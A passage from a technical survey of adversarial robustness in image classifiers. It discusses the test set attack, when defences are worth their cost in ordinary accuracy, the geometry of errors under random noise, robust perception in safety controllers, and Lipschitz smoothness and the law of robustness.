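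His own one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, shows why volume can mislead. It produces a single point for each image. These points occupy no volume in the space of possible images, yet most undefended models misclassify nearly all of them. A random search would never hit such a point, but anyone with the gradient can compute it immediately.

He developed the objection in a paper of his own. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, agrees that the test set attack is a serious problem but denies that a lower error rate would solve it. Suppose an attacker can submit m inputs to a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. After finding one mistake, the attacker submits it again and again, so the error rate over the whole attack is about

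$$\tilde r = \frac{m-1/r}{m}$$

If a classifier has an ordinary error rate of 2% and an attacker makes 10,000 submissions, the attacker needs about 50 attempts to find the first mistake and then repeats it 9,950 times. The classifier is therefore wrong about 99.5% of the time. Keeping that figure down to 5% would require an ordinary error rate of roughly 0.01%. On many tasks, the labels are probably too ambiguous for any classifier to achieve this.

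By the same formula, both of the CIFAR-10 networks above would be wrong on more than 99.7% of 10,000 submissions. The difference between 8 and 21 attempts would matter little to an attacker who can try repeatedly. Goodfellow has the stronger argument on this point, although his formula doesn't support adversarial training either. He says that existing adversarial training doesn't help against the test set attack and often makes it slightly easier.

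How much an average error rate matters depends on what happens to an attacker who fails. Goodfellow compares two cases. Someone trying out patterned glasses at a guarded entrance risks arrest each time, so a low error rate is a deterrent. But people who want to spread a fake political picture can upload hundreds of candidates from anonymous accounts until one gets past a detector. Even a detector with 99% accuracy could do harm, because the picture that gets through gains credibility by passing. The same distinction applies to robust accuracy, which is also an average over images.

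Goodfellow proposes models that keep changing after deployment. The simplest stores every input it receives and gives no answer when one is repeated, which keeps the error rate in his example at or below 2%. He presents it only as a demonstration. Attackers could add a little noise to the input each time they submit it, or use their own copy of the model to find thousands of different inputs in advance that it gets wrong. Ordinary users would also go without answers, for instance when two recipients of the same email both check whether it is spam.

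The test set attack is also weaker when the attacker needs a specific wrong answer. With ten classes and errors spread evenly, the attacker needs about 500 attempts instead of 50. For speech recognition, where the output can be any sentence, waiting for a specific error is practically hopeless.

### How often an attacker must appear

Goodfellow's part of the joint paper proposes a way to choose between models. It's usually too optimistic to assume that no attacker will ever appear, and too pessimistic to assume that every input comes from one. So let p be the share of inputs that come from attackers. If a model's error rate is c on ordinary inputs and a on attacked ones, its overall error rate is (1 − p)c + pa. Write u for the undefended model and d for the defended one. The defended model makes fewer errors overall once p exceeds

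$$p^*=\frac{c_d-c_u}{(c_d-c_u)+(a_u-a_d)}$$

The numerator is how much the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the other term in the denominator is how much it raises accuracy under attack.

The paper's example is adversarial logit pairing (ALP), a defence that Goodfellow had developed with Kannan and Kurakin. It extends adversarial training by also pushing the network to give an image and its perturbed copy similar scores. ALP is more accurate overall than an undefended model only if attackers supply at least 7.1% of the inputs. This threshold implies that ALP gained about 13 percentage points of accuracy under attack for each point it lost on ordinary images.

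A third model, trained with a variant of PGD, was more accurate than ALP on ordinary images and more robust than the undefended model. But at every value of p, one of those two had a lower overall error rate.

Mądry's CIFAR-10 network lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy in reaching a robust accuracy of 45.8%. By the same calculation, if the ordinary network got every attacked image wrong, the defence would raise overall accuracy once attackers supplied more than about 15% of the inputs. That share seems high for most deployed image classifiers, although it could plausibly occur in some kinds of material sent to a content filter.

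These thresholds depend on the strength of the attacks used to measure the defences. The ALP figure comes from an attack with ten steps, and if a stronger attack halved the defence's gain, the threshold would rise from 7.1% to about 13%. If it removed the gain entirely, no share of attackers would justify the loss of ordinary accuracy. Stronger attacks often reduce a defence's measured gain. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the original papers included attempts to test each defence with attacks adapted to it.

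The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true. As Gilmer and colleagues note, losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than letting a spam message through. The calculation also assumes that attackers use the norm-bounded attack. If they knock the sign over instead, the defence doesn't help and still reduces accuracy.

### Machine learning or security

Gilmer and colleagues argue that researchers who want to improve security should start from a real system and what its attackers actually do. They give the example of a spam filter designed to resist deliberate misspellings of typical spam words, which spammers were using at the time. It didn't stop every attack, but it dealt with a common one. Some of the best defences may lie outside the classifier. A voice assistant could alert its owner whenever it receives a command, and a phone can check the depth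 and heat of a face as well as its picture.

They suggest that everyone else should present work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning. An error that an optimiser finds is still an error worth removing if possible. Goodfellow adds in a footnote that such basic research may eventually help security too.

Researchers would also test models differently, by collecting families of changes that preserve an image's content, training on some of them and testing on the rest. Accuracy on the held-out families is much easier to measure reliably than worst-case accuracy within a norm ball, though Gilmer and colleagues concede that it is less informative about an intelligent attacker.

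Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm ball as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and they hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions optimise the norm-bounded score directly, and these methods didn't seem to carry over to harder problems.

In the talk *Developments in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tramèr (2019) asked on one slide whether l_p robustness was "An Over-studied Toy Problem?" More than a thousand papers had appeared by then. He named one real setting that resembles the standard rules, ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance, but even there he saw no particular reason to use an l_p ball. He complained that defences stop working when any one assumption of the game changes, and that pushing the benchmark score too far can do harm.

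Tramèr and Boneh report in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that a defence built for one type of perturbation gives no guarantee against others and sometimes makes a model more vulnerable to them. They prove that some trade-off between types is unavoidable in a simple statistical setting. Training against several types at once helps, but in experiments Tramèr presented, robust accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower on one dataset and about 20 lower on another than when training and testing on a single type. On CIFAR-10, one model kept 66% accuracy when the attacker could choose between a small l_∞ change and a small rotation or shift, but only 56% when the attacker could blend the two.

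Tramèr's evidence of harm comes from MNIST, where some models resist l_∞ changes of 0.4. A change of that size can reduce the contrast between a white stroke and its black background from 1 to 0.2, and at 0.5 an attacker could turn every image the same grey. Changes this large can make people read a digit differently while the model's answer stays the same. On such images, people agreed with an undefended model more often than with the highly robust one. Some of the robust models had certificates.

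## The case for worst-case testing without an attacker

An engineer may want to know whether a model fails anywhere inside a norm ball, even if no real attacker would stay inside it. The adversary is then only a method of searching for failures, and the danger is that the model meets one by chance, such as under a combination of light, sensor noise and camera angle that nobody thought to test.

### Failures too rare to sample

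If a system fails on one input in a billion, as in the example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random tests will reveal a failure with probability

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6}\approx 0.0009995$$

or just under 0.1%. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the tester would need about three billion trials. Such a rare failure can still matter, because a camera running at 30 frames a second produces almost a billion frames in a year.

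An optimiser can look for such failures directly, but its result covers only the inputs it could reach. A typical evaluation searches a small ball around each of 10,000 test images, but nearly every image a deployed system receives will lie outside all of those balls. To draw conclusions about new images, the tester has to treat the 10,000 as a random sample, so the limits of random testing apply again. If the search finds no errors around any of them, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about three in 10,000 new images from the same source have an error within the ball, a bound far above one in a billion.

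Finding a failure also doesn't show how often it would happen by chance. Goodfellow argued that attackers care how easily they can find errors, regardless of how much of the input space those errors occupy. Without an attacker, the relevant measure is the probability that an ordinary input will cause an error. The case for worst-case testing then depends on how adversarial errors relate to ordinary ones.

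### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this relation on an artificial dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as "Adversarial Spheres". The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on.

"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from two concentric spheres, and the network made no mistakes on 20 million new points. The paper then ran PGD from random points on the inner sphere, returning to the sphere after every step so that the correct answer couldn't change. This search easily found errors that the 20 million random tests had missed, at an average distance of only 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25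 apart.

A simpler network shows how a model can be right almost everywhere without learning the correct rule. It rotates the input, squares each coordinate, multiplies each square by a weight, and checks whether the sum exceeds 1. It classifies every point correctly if all 500 weights lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors in 20 million tests, yet well over half of its weights were outside that range. A random point is spread across all the coordinates, so the effects of the wrong weights average out, but an attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards coordinates where they don't.

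When the researchers started this network with every weight correct, further training reduced the average loss but introduced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps. Ordinary test scores would have shown only an improvement. The same network learned a perfect solution when it started from ordinary weights and had unlimited fresh data, so the errors weren't inevitable.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every model on this dataset. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a model misclassifies, and n the number of dimensions. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most roughly

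$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.10. Doubling it would require an error rate below two in a million.

The limit exists because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. The errors are farthest from the average point when they form a single cap around a pole, but even a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator.

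Real images aren't spread evenly over a sphere, and the researchers' check on MNIST suggests that the theorem doesn't carry over directly. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The network was therefore much more fragile than its error rate required, and there was room to make it more robust without reducing its test error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

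### From errors in noise to the nearest error

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) examines errors on noisy copies of an image instead of on clean images. Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n values of a correctly classified image. If the decision boundary is a flat plane at distance d from the original image, and everything beyond it is an error, then the errors fill a half-space.

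Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane can carry the image across. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however large n is. The error rate μ is the probability that it exceeds d:

$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)\quad\text{and therefore}\quad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes an error rate of 1%, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the boundary is about 2.33σ, or 0.23, away. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, or about 39. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is.

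For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a length of about 5.5, which is only 24 times the distance to the boundary. In three dimensions, the noise would have a length of about 0.17, and the boundary would be farther away than the typical noisy copy. The gap between random and worst-case changes therefore grows with the number of dimensions, even when the boundary is perfectly flat.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already analysed the same geometry by asking how far one must travel in a random direction to cross the boundary. For linear classifiers, they proved that this distance is typically on the order of √n times the shortest one, because a random direction points only slightly towards the boundary. For the image above, √n is about 388. The ratio of 167 is smaller because only 1% of noisy copies have to cross.

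They also studied an attacker who can change the input only along m randomly chosen directions and their combinations. If the input has n dimensions, the shortest successful change is then about √(n/m) times as long as it would be without this restriction. When m is 1% of n, that is about ten times as long, which may still be too small to see. A classifier that is very vulnerable to worst-case changes is therefore also vulnerable to changes that are mostly random and only slightly adversarial.

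The boundaries of neural networks curve, but Fawzi and colleagues proved that similar results hold if the curvature is small enough. They tested the prediction for restricted attackers on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. When attackers could use between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions, the average distance was always within 10% of the prediction. They didn't measure the curvature condition, which is difficult in so many dimensions, but the boundaries looked nearly flat in two-dimensional slices, except where several classes met.

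### Whether adversarial errors are a separate phenomenon

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's prediction. Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network differed the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

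Two-dimensional slices through the space of images often showed the PGD error and an error from random noise in the same connected region. The formula fit some individual images less well. Noise made one network mistake a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time, so the formula predicted that the nearest "poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246. A search for that class found one at 0.189, but a search for an error of any class found one at 0.024.

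On these networks, then, adversarial examples are mostly the nearest points of error regions that random noise also enters, so they don't look like a separate kind of error. Gilmer and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the spheres, where a small change would correct a typical error, so there is no special mark of tampering for a detector to find. This strengthens the case for worst-case testing, because searching for nearby errors also gives information about failures that happen by chance.

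However, "natural consequence" is too strong. The formula works in both directions, so one could equally call errors in noise a consequence of a nearby boundary. The formula also doesn't explain why training puts the boundary so close to the image.

The half-space result for clean images is an approximation supported by experiments. For noisy images, Ford and colleagues could use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which is a theorem. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This holds for any model and any shape of error region, but it does not limit the distance from the clean original to the nearest error, which could be large.

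The inequality can be read in reverse to show when a local search can rule out very rare failures. If σ is 0.1 and at least half of the noisy copies have no error within a distance of 0.6, the error rate in that noise must be below one in a billion. If the share of such copies is well above half, a tester could establish this bound from a few hundred copies, whereas random testing would take billions. However, each copy needs a certificate that there is no error within that distance, because a failed attack does not prove it. The bound also applies only to this type of noise around this image.

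Ford and colleagues suggest using noise as a quick check on new defences. They examined some of the published defences that had appeared to work only because they hid the gradient from attackers, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Failing this check doesn't prove a defence is broken, though. Mądry's MNIST network resists small l_∞ changes, apparently by turning grey pixels black or white, yet it handles Gaussian noise worse than an ordinary network.

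### From a robust classifier to a safe system

Whether a rare error causes harm depends on how the rest of the system responds. Mangal and colleagues argue that more robust perception can make the whole system safer. They infer this from two observations in research on vision-based control: more accurate perception allows stronger safety guarantees, and models trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on inputs where they are locally robust.

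The second observation comes from work on DeepDECS, a method for designing controllers. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues first presented it in 2022 and describe it in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2024). In one example, a mobile robot might collide with another moving machine. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether a collision is coming, and the controller decides whether to go or wait. The robot must have at least a 0.9 probability of completing its journey without a collision, and the designers also want the journey to be short.

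The system checks whether the network's confidence in each prediction, after a correction for overconfidence, is at least 0.8, and whether a certificate shows the prediction to be locally robust. The designers use a test set to measure how often the network is right for each combination of check results. They put these rates into a Markov chain, a model of the system's possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. Software then searches for controllers that meet the requirements, for example by acting boldly when both checks pass and cautiously when they fail.

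Here a certificate is useful even without an attacker, because it is a sign that the network is probably right. But this doesn't show that a more robust network would make the robot safer, because the comparison is between different inputs to the same network. Training for robustness produces a different network, which may be less accurate overall. By Mangal's first observation, that loss of accuracy could weaken the guarantee.

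The other study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), analysed an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways, but didn't test its robustness. The system's network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera image how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is heading. The researchers replaced the camera and network with a table of how often TaxiNet confuses one position with another, measured on 11,108 images. They could then use standard software to calculate the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees.

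Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects doubtful images and takes another reading. After too many rejections, the system stops or switches to a safe mode. About 82% of the images passed. They note that a local robustness check could do this job, but they couldn't use an existing one on TaxiNet, so they used rules extracted from the network instead. Their model gives every new reading the same 82% chance of passing, although glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next.

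The analysis assumes that the test images represent what the camera will see, and that this never changes. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) presents SADEEPDECS, a successor to DeepDECS that drops the second assumption. The new system monitors the robot's inputs for distribution shift, updates the network to make it more robust, and computes a new controller. A second copy of the software keeps the robot running in the meantime.

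Engineers can also search for rare failures without norm balls. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) describes a program that looks for simulated drives in which a lane-keeping or automatic braking system becomes unsafe, then uses them to design a controller that tolerates perception errors. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) does something similar for aircraft taxiing, working out which starting positions lead to failure. Vision errors caused the most trouble near the edges of the runway, and the camera's off-centre position made the failures asymmetric. A search for small pixel changes around test images wouldn't reveal either pattern unless someone also traced how the errors affected the controller and, through it, the plane's movement.

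## The case from smoothness

A robust model could be worth having even if nobody attacked it. Training gives a network the right answers at a finite number of points, and many functions fit those answers. Some are smooth between the points, while others change abruptly. If similar inputs usually have the same label, a smooth function is more likely to be right about new inputs, and resistance to small perturbations is a sign that the network has learned one.

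Researchers made this argument about two decades before Szegedy's group described adversarial examples. Most of them wanted better accuracy on new data and had no attacker in mind.

### Noise and gradient penalties

A simple way to encourage smoothness is to add random noise to the training inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out the effect. Take a model f with a single output, and let the loss be the squared error. If the noise η has mean zero and variance σ² in each input value, expanding f around x and averaging over the noise gives

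$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\eta)-y)^2\big]\approx (f(x)-y)^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2+\sigma^2\,(f(x)-y)\,\nabla^2 f(x)$$

where ∇²f is the sum of the second derivatives. Near the best fit, f(x) is close to the average label at x, so the last term roughly cancels over the data. The ordinary loss remains, plus a penalty on the squared gradient. Tikhonov regularisation is the general name for such penalties, which favour smooth solutions. For a linear model the formula is exact, and the penalty is σ² times the squared length of the weight vector.

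Drucker and LeCun (1992), in *Improving Generalization Performance Using Double Backpropagation*, had already penalised gradients directly, without noise. Their training objective included a penalty on the squared size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input.

Adversarial training replaces the average over noise with the worst case. Write g for the gradient of the loss at x. To first order, a perturbation δ raises the loss by δ·g, so

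$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\delta\cdot g\;=\;L(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The l_q norm is the dual of the l_p norm. Under an l_∞ budget of ε, the best perturbation is the fast gradient sign step, which raises the loss by ε times the l_1 norm of the gradient. Under an l_2 budget of ε, the best perturbation is a step along the gradient, which raises the loss by ε times the gradient's l_2 norm.

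The approximation is good only if the gradient stays nearly constant inside the ball. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of l_2 distance, the error for an l_2 budget ε is at most βε²/2. A network can have a small gradient at the training points and still curve sharply nearby, and a first-order penalty then gives little protection against a multi-step attack.

A small loss gradient can also come from overconfidence, which is why PGD failed against some networks in Croce and Hein's tests. For two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin in favour of the correct class, and the size of its gradient is the size of m's gradient divided by 1 + e^m. If m is 1 and the network's scores are all multiplied by ten, the scores change ten times as fast with the input, but the loss gradient becomes about 590 times smaller. The decision boundary stays the same.

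In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) looked for the small perturbation δ to an input x that most changed the model's predicted class probabilities, and penalised that change in the probabilities. The penalty uses only the model's own predictions and needs no labels, so it also works on unlabelled images, which are usually much easier to collect.

The search needs a second-order approximation because the measure of change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0, so its gradient there is zero. Near that point the divergence is approximately ½δᵀHδ, where H is its matrix of second derivatives at δ = 0. Under this approximation, the worst δ of l_2 length ε points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, and the penalty is ½ε² times that eigenvalue. Multiplying a random vector by H a few times gives a rough estimate of the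 eigenvector's direction.

This form of adversarial training aims for accuracy on ordinary data. It still needs labelled examples to determine the classes, because a model that gave every image the same probabilities would reduce the penalty to zero.

### Linear classifiers and support vector machines

For a linear classifier, the link between robustness and penalties needs no approximation. Let the label y be +1 or −1, so that the signed score y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. Under an l_∞ budget,

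$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=y\,(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

For a linear classifier, adversarial training subtracts ε times the l_1 norm of the weights from each example's signed score before computing the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in 2014 that this differs from adding an l_1 penalty to the loss. The subtraction has little effect once the classifier gets an example right by a wide margin, whereas an added penalty keeps pushing the weights toward zero.

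An added penalty corresponds to a different adversary. Support vector machines minimise the hinge loss, max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0), plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that for l_2 distances

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2\le c}\;\sum_i \max\big(1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b),0\big)\;=\;c\,\|w\|_2+\sum_i\max\big(1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b),0\big)$$

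provided that no linear classifier separates the training examples perfectly. Moving one example by a distance r can raise its hinge loss by at most r‖w‖, so a total budget of c can add at most c‖w‖. The adversary can reach this maximum by spending the whole budget on a misclassified example, because its loss rises with every step in the wrong direction. If the classes are separable, there may be no such example, and the right-hand side is only an upper bound.

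In Xu and colleagues' theorem, all the training examples share one disturbance budget, c. In adversarial training each example has its own budget of c, so the total disturbance across m examples can reach mc. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that ordinary regularisation protects against the attacks in Mądry's threat model. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets overly conservative when disturbances are more like noise than attacks.

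They also used robustness to explain why regularised support vector machines do well on new data. Their proof treats the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set. As both sets grow, one can pair almost every test example with a training example of the same class within a distance c, so the regularisation penalty bounds the difference in loss. They conclude that robustness is "the reason" these classifiers generalise. That conclusion is too strong, because earlier proofs had reached the same result by measuring the complexity of the classifiers, and a second proof doesn't show which property is responsible.

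In practice, this means the norm should reflect how the data vary. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the training set in two, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and using the differences to choose the norm and the strength of the penalty.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

A Lipschitz constant can certify a radius within which the predicted class does not change, whereas a penalty only encourages smoothness. Suppose f maps an image to its vector of class scores and has l_2 Lipschitz constant L. Moving the image by δ then moves the vector by at most L‖δ‖.

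The model changes its answer only if some class b overtakes the current winner a. The gap between their scores is the dot product of f(x) with a vector that has +1 in position a, −1 in position b and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the gap can shrink by at most √2L‖δ‖. If the margin is m, the prediction is constant for every perturbation with

$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

With a margin of 2 and L = 10, the radius is 2/14.14, or about 0.14, which happens to nearly match Mangal's budget of 36/255. The simpler formula m/(2L) gives a radius of 0.1 because it allows both scores to move by the full amount at once.

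The radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to L. Multiplying every score by ten makes the function ten times steeper and the margin ten times larger, so the radius stays the same.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a two-part model. A network turns an image into an embedding, a shorter list of numbers, and a simple classifier then labels the embedding by comparing it with stored examples. If the classifier's answer is stable within a distance ε of the embedding, and the network is L-Lipschitz around the image, the whole model is stable within ε/L of the image.

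To keep L small, the method adds Gaussian noise to training images and penalises the network when the noise moves the embedding too far. This takes much less computation than searching for the worst perturbation at every step. On MNIST, the combined model kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.20, while accuracy essentially collapsed for every model without the constraint.

Sampling doesn't prove that the constraint holds, so Khan and colleagues describe their robustness as empirical. Random directions usually miss the steepest slope, as Fawzi's group showed. For a linear score on MNIST's 784 inputs, the slope along a random direction is typically about 1/28 of the steepest. A network could therefore pass many noise checks and still have a much larger Lipschitz constant than the checks suggest. Networks with a known constant, such as LipNeXt, don't have this problem.

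### Whether smooth functions generalise

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, gave a general theorem that links robustness to performance on new data. They divide the space of all labelled inputs into K cells, chosen without looking at the training set. A learning algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if, whenever a training example and some other labelled input share a cell, the learned model's losses on them differ by at most ε. (This ε measures a difference in loss and isn't a perturbation budget.) If n training examples come independently from the same distribution as the test data, and no loss exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

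$$\big|\text{test loss}-\text{training loss}\big|\;\le\;\varepsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The ε term accounts for differences within a cell, and the square-root term accounts for the chance that some cells hold too many or too few of the training examples.

If a classifier has no decision boundary within a distance γ of any training example, and each cell has a diameter below γ and contains only one label, then every input in an occupied cell has the same loss as the training example there, so ε is zero. If the loss is instead Lipschitz with constant c, cells of diameter γ give ε = cγ. Smaller cells reduce ε but increase K.

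In high dimensions, the number of cells K is enormous. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so K can be at most about 100, or roughly ten cells per digit class, to keep the square root at or below 0.05 with 95% confidence (taking M = 1). But dividing the range of each of the 784 pixels in half produces 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, a number with 237 digits. The theorem still holds with that partition, but its bound is too loose to imply anything about MNIST.

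For neural networks, Xu and Mannor's value of ε grows exponentially with depth but doesn't depend on the number of units in a layer. If each layer can double a difference, ten layers can multiply it by 1,024.

*Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) reduced the dependence on K with bounds that depend on the training samples. In simulations on common datasets, these bounds were exponentially better than the original bound.

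Even a tight bound of this kind limits only the gap between training and test loss. A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly smooth but does equally badly on training and test data. The theorem also doesn't imply that a fragile model will generalise poorly. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that a model that does well on new data need not come from a robust algorithm. Ordinary image networks, for example, label new photographs accurately even though they have adversarial examples.

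Xu and Mannor also proved that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust", and concluded that robustness is essential to learning. However, weak robustness only requires the average loss on a fresh sample to be no higher than the training loss, in the limit and for nearly all samples, which is close to a restatement of generalisation. The definition doesn't involve distance between inputs, so a network can satisfy it even if every photograph has an adversarial example next to it.

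### The law of robustness

How large must a model be to fit its training data smoothly? Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and on how closely the model fits. About n parameters are generally enough to fit n points, but then the constant is at least of order √d, which is 28 for MNIST. Keeping it bounded as the dimension grows takes about nd parameters, d times as many.

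The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The labels contain noise that no function of the input can predict, and the model's average squared error on the training set is below the variance of that noise. The model must therefore have memorised some of it.
- A small change to the parameters causes only a limited change in the function, and the parameters aren't enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that a smooth function rarely strays far from its average.

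Formally, the last condition requires that for some constant c, every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L satisfies

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

With d = 784 and both c and L equal to 1, the probability that the output for a random input differs from its mean by 0.5 or more is below 10⁻⁴². Suitably scaled high-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres behave this way.

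The proof starts from a single function, chosen before anyone sees the data. Suppose the labels are random, half +1 and half −1. A smooth function is nearly constant on most inputs, so it can't often be near both values. The probability that it fits all n points is at most about exp(−nd/L²). With N candidate functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times as large, so N must be at least about exp(nd/L²) for a fit to be likely. A model with p parameters behaves roughly like e^p distinct functions, again up to logarithmic factors, which gives p ≥ nd/L².

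Bubeck and Sellke also show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough for a smooth fit when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Any two training points are then very likely to be at least 1 apart. The model stores each point with its label and centres a smooth bump on the point, whose height equals the label and which falls to zero at a distance of 1.

This construction also shows why a smooth fit doesn't guarantee generalisation. The model has a small Lipschitz constant and no training error, but a new point on the sphere is very likely to be more than 1 away from every stored point too, so the model outputs zero whatever the true label is. Bubeck and Sellke describe the relation between their setting and test error as an open problem.

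They compared the law with Mądry's experiments on MNIST, though they call the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. The law estimates the parameters needed by multiplying the number of images, here 60,000, by their dimension. Digits don't vary in 784 independent ways, so their effective dimension is lower than their pixel count. If it is between 15 and 150, the law predicts between one and ten million parameters, compared with 47 million using all 784 pixels.

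Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model for ImageNet would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, when robustly trained networks had between 100 million and a billion. Their estimate assumed that the effective dimension of the images was about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixels. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for that dimension. Multiplying 40 by the number of training images gives a requirement of about 560 million parameters, which the larger networks of the time already met. They give a reason why the relevant dimension could be higher than such estimates, but nobody knows its value well, and the prediction depends on it.

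The proven constants make the bound much weaker than its rate suggests. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the theorem with a factor of ε/512 in front of the square root. Here ε is how far the training error falls below the noise level, and it can't exceed 1. Even in the most favourable case, with ε and c both equal to 1, the bound for MNIST's 47 million exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 180 parameters. The law is therefore better evidence of how the required size grows than of the size any particular network needs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves versions without the assumption that is hardest to check on real images.

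The law also gives only a necessary condition. A large model can be smooth, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce a smooth one. And the size requirement need not apply if training stops before the model starts to memorise noise.

### Local and global smoothness

The Lipschitz constant in these results is global, meaning the steepest slope anywhere, including at inputs that no camera would produce. A local constant covers only the neighbourhood of one input. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data with an exponentially small average squared gradient while its global constant is large, because the steep parts occupy almost no volume. A gradient penalty averaged over the data could miss steep parts that an attacker might find.

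A local constant gives a larger radius, provided it holds throughout that radius. But computing even a global constant exactly is NP-hard for two-layer networks, so no known method is fast in general. Researchers usually bound each layer's constant and multiply the bounds. If each of 20 layers has a bound 10% too high, the product is 6.7 times too high and the certified radius is 6.7 times too small. Mangal and colleagues add that standard attention layers, which most large language models use, have no global Lipschitz bound.

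They are still optimistic about global constants because of a result by Leino (2023). If differently labelled inputs are far enough apart, some function classifies them all correctly and has the same slope everywhere that matters, so its margin divided by its Lipschitz constant is the exact distance to the boundary. With two classes, the signed distance to the boundary is one such function. It may be hard to learn, though. Near a corner in the boundary, the points at a given distance from the boundary form a curve, and a piecewise-linear network needs many pieces to approximate that curve. Leino found that networks need more capacity to represent such a function than to represent a boundary that is robust but hard to certify.

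### Models that ignore too much

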